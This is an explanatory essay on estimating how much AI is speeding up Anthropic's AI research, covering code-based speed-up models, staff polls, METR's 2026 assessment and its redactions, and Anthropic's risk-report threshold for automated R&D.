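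In September 2026, Anthropic added the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three kinds of information that would help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

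Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

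The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, even if the ratings are generous. But the index measures who does the work, not how much faster researchers get it done. If the 26% were work that used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, they would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, if much of what it leads is new work of little value.

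In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Someone who has to keep checking on an agent saves less time than the length of the task suggests. OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028, would require much more independence.

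### From eight times the code to a speed-up above 2

In July 2026, Kwa tried to calculate the researcher speed-up implied by eight times as much code. He defined this speed-up as how many times faster all researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to achieve as much without AI.

He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In the simplest version of his model,

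research output = code^c × other work^(1 − c),

where c is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. Code has risen eightfold and other work hasn't changed, so with c = 0.5 the speed-up is √8, or about 2.8.

Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2 only if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, they could have used at most twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so Kwa infers that extra code must partly substitute for other work. For example, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of spending longer choosing one to test.

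Nobody knows how good a substitute it is, so Kwa repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution, σ. For each one, he worked out how much faster people must have become at coding to produce eight times as much:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
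| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers shift their time to that other work, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much code in the remaining hours. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller increase in coding speed is enough. The overall speed-up is nearly the same in both cases. Kwa thinks researchers code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would rule out elasticities of substitution below 0.5.

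The agreement between the rows is partly luck. To a first approximation, the effect of σ on the result is proportional to

(ln M)²/2 − ln M,

where M is the increase in code. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be 8. With 20 times as much code, the choice of elasticity would matter a great deal.

The result depends much more on how much time researchers used to spend coding. If they spent a third of their time on it, the speed-up in the simplest model is exactly 2, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it.

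He also considered that AI may help less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment, than with low-stakes code. That lowered the speed-up to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything other than coding, the speed-up in the simplest model would be 3.2. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

### Why his colleagues disagree

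Kwa's argument requires the extra code to be worth writing. He lists three reasons why it might not be.

AI-written code may be longer. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and their finished changes contained an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they were allowed to use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1.

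He doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of two. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem to be much wordier. The argument is reasonable, though he concedes that code could become more bloated if people no longer have time to read it.

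Researchers may also be writing code they barely need. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. His model allows for some of this, because it assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the last. But it also assumes that people stop when their time would be better spent elsewhere. If they keep going because writing code with AI is fun, the amount of code they write no longer indicates how much it is worth.

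Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that AI could plausibly double a researcher's speed but thinks this calculation is weak evidence for it. He suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, which Kwa's simplest formula converts to a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Rush also objects more broadly that "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully".

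He also questions whom the figure covers. It includes everyone who contributes code, and Anthropic makes products as well as models. An engineer who uses Claude to add ten features to an app may be doing useful work without advancing research. Kwa accepts that Anthropic's research speed-up would be lower if the gains were mostly outside research. Without separate figures for research code, his result is better read as an estimate, probably a high one, of the speed-up for Anthropic's technical staff in general.

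### Doubts about the fourfold figure

The other main source is what researchers say about themselves. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without any AI. Anthropic found large gains plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. (By October, staff were reporting gains of up to twelvefold in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, Infobae reports.)

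Ryan Greenblatt was much more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out his view that the claim could mean several things:

- Everyone at the company might as well be working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- The company might as well have four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

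The first would be the most impressive, and it is what Kwa estimated. Four times as many employees would achieve less than the same people working four times as fast, because larger teams have more trouble dividing up the work. Last week's work probably included things that people did only because AI made them easy.

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the first quantity was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the true figure were 4, he would have shortened his median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3. He thought well-informed people at Anthropic privately believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than 4.

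His stronger point was that Anthropic had said very little about what the poll asked or how long people spent answering, even though the poll was almost the only direct public evidence about a model that outsiders couldn't use. In June, Anthropic explained that the question was about projects people would have worked on regardless. That wording should exclude extra work that people take on because AI makes it easier, but Anthropic also said that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

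### From faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt also estimated what a researcher speed-up would do for AI progress. His rough formula is

research progress = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

With the same experiment compute, researchers who work four times as fast make research go about 2.1 times as fast. He then assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect:

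capability progress = ⅔ × research progress + ⅓.

A fourfold researcher speed-up therefore makes models improve about 1.75 times as fast. The table applies the same two steps to the other estimates, with all figures given as multiples of the rate without AI. For estimates based on code, the researcher speed-up comes from Kwa's simplest formula.

| Starting point | Useful code | Researcher speed-up | Research progress | Capability progress |
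|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, all of it useful | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Allowing for longer code | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rush's suggested corrections | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | | 4 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| Greenblatt's guess | | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

An eightfold rise in code can thus mean that models improve only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Rush's corrections to Kwa's calculation, which starts from lines of code, give almost the same result as Greenblatt's guess, which starts from an outsider's general impression. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because Rush offered his numbers only as an illustration.

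The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on researcher speed is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Across that range, a fourfold researcher speed-up would make capability progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. This conversion is about as uncertain as the researcher speed-up itself.

How uplift translates into faster progress matters most for judging how close Anthropic is to doubling its rate of progress, which the company treats as a warning sign. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it was seeing. If the poll's answer of 4-fold is taken literally, that means 40-fold. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3. Kwa's figure is 3.5, but he uses only the first of Greenblatt's two steps, so it is the uplift needed to double the speed of research. With both steps, an uplift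 of 3.5 would make models improve about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have meant 40 on the scale of the poll, which mostly captures impressions, in which case the 4 shouldn't be taken literally either.

Kwa adds that a modest speed-up from AI comes on top of the gains from growing computing power. If a company's compute triples each year, its research input grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year under the same formula, even if its staff never get any faster.

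### What trials and surveys found

METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower, is now mainly of historical interest. It used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR randomly chose which tasks the 16 developers could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, an error Kwa attributes partly to their inexperience with AI tools.

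The slowdown almost certainly doesn't apply to Anthropic's researchers in 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and actual effects is more relevant, because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason, but that doesn't mean they can tell a twofold gain from a fourfold one.

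METR's follow-up, later in 2025, missed many of the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI, because developers no longer wanted to work without it. A trial like this will tend to understate the benefit, and the understatement grows as AI becomes more useful.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The largest group was academics and PhD students, followed by software engineers, researchers, and founders and managers. The survey asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful AI made their work to them, their team or their bosses.

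The median respondent estimated that AI increased their speed 3-fold. For value, the median estimate was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. Respondents also gave past and future estimates, and the median increase in value was 1.3-fold for March 2025, 2-fold for March 2026 and 2.5-fold for March 2027.

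These people weren't a representative sample. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work in only two cases, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, which could have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

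None of this measures research results. The closest evidence comes from the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Counting finished code or experiments would have made the agents look far more productive than they were.

### Why self-reports are usually too high

Suppose a researcher used to spend a week on each analysis. With AI, the analysis takes half a week, and the researcher spends the other half building a dashboard that would have taken four weeks by hand. Together, the two tasks would have taken five weeks without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report being five times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only a tenth as much as the analysis, the week's work is worth 1.1 times as much as before.

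METR thinks respondents to Anthropic's polls may be considering the tasks they do now instead of those they would have done without AI. They also have to imagine working without AI, which they may not have done for a year, and they won't spend long on that in a quick poll. Those who like AI most may be the most willing to answer.

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up one person may not hold for a whole company. If everyone writes code faster, the code may pile up at the next step. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

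Self-reports can also understate AI's benefit, because a question about speed misses cases where AI lets someone do a more valuable task that they couldn't have done at all. But METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments and studies of real workplaces. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since most of the experiments used older models. It still makes sense to assume that a self-reported speed-up is too high unless there is a particular reason not to.

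### What better measurements would need

Better surveys would be the easiest way to improve the evidence. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more realistic view than individual researchers. It would also like to survey the same people each year and check whether their forecasts come true. Greenblatt would prefer a third party to survey employees who understand the different meanings of "productivity", rather than a representative sample.

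Companies could also check the assumptions behind calculations like Kwa's. They know, or could find out, how much time researchers spent coding before AI and how much they spend now. They could separate research code from product code. To find out how much longer AI's code is, they could have a model remove unnecessary lines from samples of human-written and AI-written code and compare how much each shrinks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures including how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes on capital such as chips.

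Outsiders can measure little of this themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Each company can choose the measure that suits it, and companies don't have to use the same one.

A trial inside a company would be more convincing than any of these. METR suggests a version of its survey in which some respondents actually lose access to AI for a month, to show what they would give up to keep it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of that month's salary, but the answers varied so widely that METR considers them weak evidence. To measure research results, a company would have to withdraw AI from whole teams for long enough to compare their discoveries with those of teams that kept it. The company would lose more research this way as AI improves, because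 the teams without it would fall further behind.

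## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to records that outside researchers almost never see. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

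METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

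Before seeing the evidence, METR would have found a clear acceleration surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, explains that research brings diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so some other input would probably have had to increase remarkably.

### What METR could see

Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the data, which included:

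- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them
- past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and in the use of chips and data
- the training compute that went into different kinds of work
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much AI helped each team
- lines of code, and spending on AI agents over time
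- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of subjects but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

This let METR test explanations that outsiders can only guess at. For example, training records can show whether a company's faster progress came from larger training runs, and staff records can show whether it simply hired more people.

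Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help must have prevented many misunderstandings, but it also means METR saw much of the evidence after Anthropic's staff had selected and prepared it.

### Progress at 1.9 times the old rate

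METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which models go into the calculation:

| Models and method | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
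| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

According to Infobae, METR attributed the difference between the first two rows to having data on newer models. The other figures come from Bot Mutiny. METR also tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast. The lowest figures in the range therefore seem to come from a few unusual choices.

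METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is a little wider than the confidence interval. That makes sense, because the interval mainly reflects how far the scores scatter around the trend and doesn't allow for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

### Why the public index doesn't show the same change

On Epoch AI's public index, the best models kept improving at about 15 points a year up to September 2026. One reason for the difference is that METR had scores for three models the public hadn't seen, all better than any model the public could use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the first, codenamed Model 2, in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

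The newest models matter so much because competing explanations can imply the same scores at first. Suppose Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year. If the rate doubled in October 2025, the index would rise 15 points by April 2026 and 30 points by October. Now suppose the rate never changed, but one unusually large model added an extra 7.5 points in April. The index would still rise 15 points by April, but only 22.5 by October. Someone who saw only the models up to April couldn't tell the two cases apart.

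Another reason is that a company can speed up without moving the frontier if it starts from behind. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below Google's best model. If Anthropic had improved by 28.5 points a year while the frontier rose by 15, it would have closed that gap in under four months and begun to pull the public frontier upwards in early 2026. It didn't, because its released models gained only about 18 points a year on the public index. The rest of the difference must come from the unreleased models and from the different mix of tests in Anthropic's index. If Todd is right that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, it would rise faster when those skills improve fastest.

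METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so some of its fast progress may have been catching up. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals did, which would make the comparison with rivals misleading and the comparison with its own past fairer. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether the result was an illusion of this kind. He expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced by it.

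### Ord's objection

Toby Ord has made the strongest criticism of the benchmark result. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models did, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for this jump, the remaining progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Both readings fit the same total gain. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high adds 28.5 points in a year. A rate 1.4 times as high adds 21 points, and a single jump of 7.5 points makes up the difference.

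METR is confident that training compute didn't start to grow faster, but this only partly answers Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in sudden jumps. A reader of the analysis by Forecasting AI Futures had made a similar point about Mythos Preview in the spring. A company that delays training a larger class of model will see a one-time gain when it trains one, even if its spending over several years follows a smooth curve. METR could have checked for this using the detailed records of training compute it had, but readers of the public version can't.

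The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that the public can see most clearly. METR says it took the doubling more seriously because of the redacted evidence. The reply fairly describes METR's reasoning, but it relies on evidence that readers haven't seen. On the public evidence alone, 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9.

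Even Ord's figure is a substantial acceleration. It also matters more for the future than the one-off jump, because a faster rate can continue.

### A slow baseline and easy tests

METR warns that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. On the public index, they gained about 13 points a year between early 2024 and late 2025, while the industry's best models gained about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate is taken to be the same as the industry's, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

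Another limitation is that the AECI consists of tasks whose answers a computer can check, so progress on vaguer work, such as deciding what to research, may have sped up less. METR is less certain about that kind of work than about its main result.

The index can also miss real progress. METR points out that mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, although 80,000 Hours reports that AI has started to solve Millennium Prize Problems, which had stumped mathematicians for decades. METR says it may also have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and further automation of research could speed progress up more.

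METR studied only Anthropic. If Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, or had found a method they lacked, its experience may not be a good guide to what is happening at OpenAI or Google.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a very uncertain judgement, not a calculation. As far as the public text shows, METR considered other explanations and then looked for signs that AI was contributing enough to account for the rest.

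METR examined the records and ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. It thought other changes, such as a burst of hiring, a large new supply of data or a research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long.

The evidence for AI as an explanation for the acceleration comes partly from the interviews. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Impressions like this are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the timing. The acceleration seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also described early signs of Claude contributing significantly by itself to several parts of the training process. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share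 of AI R&D that Claude leads also rose steeply between February and August.

A simple calculation shows what the 80% would mean. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, and everything else accounts for 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, progress would therefore be about 1.18 times as fast as it used to be, and

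1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

So AI's contribution since October 2025 would make Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, this would take a researcher speed-up of a little over 3. In October, staff reported a twelvefold gain, twice their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they were right, progress would be almost three times as fast by the same formula, which is at the very top of METR's range. The formula is rough, but this is another reason to think that the self-reports are too high.

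### Why other causes mattered in late 2025

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began. In late 2025, engineers were already merging 2.5 times as much code as before, but Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research. It would be odd if AI had suddenly doubled the pace of progress then.

This makes the 80% harder to explain. Suppose that AI caused a third of the extra progress in late 2025 and causes 80% of it now, and that progress was 1.9 times the old rate throughout. The contribution from other causes must then have fallen from 0.6 to 0.18 times the old rate while AI's contribution rose by the same amount. That could happen if, for instance, a new training method brought its largest gains in the first few months. But if the other causes had kept contributing as much as before, progress would now be about 2.3 times the old rate.

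The other possibility is that the rate has been rising within the past year, and that a single line drawn through all the scores since October 2025 hides the change. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently gone up is consistent with this. A rising rate would also be better evidence for a feedback loop than a single step, because the rate would be increasing along with AI's contribution.

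A lasting improvement in training methods, like the one reasoning models seem to have brought in 2024, remains a serious alternative explanation. METR had data on algorithmic efficiency and which staff had produced which advances, and those records probably contain the answer.

### The search for bottlenecks

METR also considered whether limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no sign of a significant limit. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the different limits changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

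METR concludes from this that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Its finding allows for that but doesn't show that it is likely. Progress could continue at twice the old rate for years without meeting any obstacle or speeding up again.

The assessment does bear on the argument about computing power. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. If METR is right that AI assistants made research much faster by writing code and suggesting ideas, that estimate is probably too pessimistic. It could still be correct if Anthropic greatly increased its experiment compute over the same period. METR's confident statement doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the growth of training compute.

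### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other AI companies move faster.

METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely.

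Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that readers therefore can't assess the evidence themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Readers can compare the benchmark results with public data, as Tadepalli did, but they have to take on trust most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the search for bottlenecks.

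Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a public reply, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was causing the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

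His argument is reasonable for details of training methods but less convincing for something like the results of a staff survey, which would help a competitor much less. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material belongs in each category. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Who asked for the assessment, and who paid

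McCandlish says that Anthropic approached METR about the assessment earlier in 2026 because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic did not pay for the report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept compensation for its work, and METR says the same on its website.

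AI companies give METR access to models and free tokens. Anthropic supplied tokens for this study, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The access matters more than the tokens, because an evaluator that annoyed a company might not be given access again. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts also raise the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

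The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied widely between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it, though Anthropic did neither. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems as embedded evaluators. Under that separate arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, can require only narrowly defined redactions, and must let METR question those redactions publicly. A future assessment of acceleration on those terms would be easier to trust.

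The timing also raises questions about Anthropic's motives. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic set a price range for its shares that would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The offering and a private sale of shares to business partners were to raise as much as $90.4 billion. Investors might well pay more for a company that improves its products at twice the old rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

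But Anthropic's public statements before the assessment suggested a smaller acceleration than METR later judged there to be. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was exaggerating to attract investors. A high figure also places a burden on Anthropic, because its own policy requires more of the company once progress has doubled.

### Anthropic's risk reports and the factor of 2

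Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR has reviewed the discussion of that risk in two of these reports.

The first report, from February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of one of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to support it. Much of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample, poorly framed questions and too few possible answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

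METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

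METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had considered full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's study that autumn was about that possibility.

The next report came out in August and covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for automated AI R&D, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By the time that threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

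Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company sounded less sure than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the report but hadn't.

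Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also said privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July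 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR was right about the wording. If an estimate of 1.97 has an error of even a tenth, the true figure could be on either side of 2, and the real uncertainty was several times larger. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was true of the central estimate, but it conveyed more confidence to the public than Anthropic had.

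### Twice as fast as what?

Part of the dispute arises because METR and Anthropic used different baselines. METR's main result compares Anthropic's present rate of progress with its past rate. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

If only the effect of AI counts, METR's central figures don't clearly reach the threshold. The calculation above gives a speed-up of about 1.6 from AI's additional help since October 2025, but AI was already helping a little before then. If that earlier help made progress 1.2 times as fast, AI's total effect would now be about 1.2 × 1.6, or 1.9. This is again close to 2, but it depends on the figure of 1.2, which nobody has measured.

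Anthropic's later estimates don't settle the matter either. In September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Because this was a minimum, it is consistent with a true value of 2, though it sounds much lower than METR's result. The estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 was also within METR's range.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared METR's findings with the text of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering where it stood under the policy and what new safety measures it was taking.

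Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours. It had earlier told investors that it might do so soon. It based the new claim on the current pace of progress and on what it expected from its next models. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was evaluating the implications, but didn't specify what it would do as a result.

Anthropic and METR now largely agree about the speed of progress. They also agree that AI is an important cause, though only METR has estimated its share. Anthropic's admission is useful evidence because the company had reasons not to make it. But Anthropic based the decision partly on a forecast, so the admission doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the rate of progress by October.

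### Researchers who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by at most 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. He said METR's report made him think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year.

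Mowshowitz changed his view much less, because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying the same thing for months. He was surprised that so many people were surprised. His "naive extrapolation" was that fully recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he added that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into a bottleneck.

These forecasts go well beyond what METR measured. The assessment reports only one clear change in rate, and METR thinks causes other than AI helped start it.

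Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's ratings of its own research instead. If the share that Claude leads keeps growing, he expects Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to full automation by the end of that year. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At that rate, it would reach 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later, so his dates don't require especially fast growth. But even if Claude led every task, people would still supervise all of them, and the last few kinds of work could take much longer to automate than the first.
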